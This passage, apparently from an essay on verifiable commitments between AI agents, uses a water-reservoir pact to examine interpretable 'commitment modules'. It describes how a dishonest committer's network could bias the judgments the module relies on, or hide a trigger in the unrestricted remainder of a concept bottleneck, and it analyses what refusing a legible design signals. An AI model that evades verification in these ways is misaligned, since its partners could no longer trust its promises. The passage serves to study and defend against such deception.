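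The module can be trusted only as far as its inputs can. The partner can read r and o from meters, but many promises depend on facts that no meter records. Suppose the pact allows retaliation only if the partner overdrew deliberately. If the committer's large network judges that from messages and circumstances, it effectively makes the decision. It might be more likely to judge an overdraft deliberate when water is scarce, and the module would then permit retaliation that breaks the pact while working exactly as certified.

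Even so, the module narrows the problem. The partner only has to predict when the large network will output "deliberate", rather than everything it might do to the reservoir. The partner can compare each of those judgments with the evidence, or have a third party make them. The pact could also limit how much water a judgment can release. Suppose the partner gains 1 if the pact is kept and loses 1,000 if the committer takes all the water it wants. The partner would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the committer will keep the pact. If the module never released more than a hundredth of that water, the loss would be 10 and the partner would need to be only about 91 per cent sure.

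As with a program that checks each withdrawal, all this assumes that the agent has no other way to take water.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the partner asks for a legible design and the committer refuses. By the logic of unravelling, the refusal looks suspicious if an honest committer could easily have agreed. It looks less suspicious the more honest committers would also have refused. The table gives three invented cases, each starting with equal numbers of honest and dishonest committers.

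| Cost of the design | Honest committers that accept | Dishonest committers that accept | Honest share of those that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| High | 2% | 0% | 49% |

A two-neuron module on the valve belongs in the top row. It costs almost nothing and reveals only the rule, so a committer that refuses it probably wants to keep the option of overdrawing. A demand to rebuild the whole agent as a weight-sparse transformer belongs in the bottom row. If running the agent costs 1 a day and the pact is worth 50 a day, a rebuild that raised running costs a hundredfold would make the pact a loss even for an honest committer, so the partner could learn almost nothing from a refusal.

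The partner learns something from a committer's agreement to use a design only if that design makes cheating harder. A dishonest committer would accept a concept bottleneck with an unrestricted remainder, for example, because it could keep its trigger in the remainder.

When the cost is high, the partner could offer to pay it. A committer that had refused only because of the cost would then agree. One that still refused might be planning to break the pact or protecting secrets that a readable network would expose. To find out which, the partner could ask for a readable module that contains only the promise.
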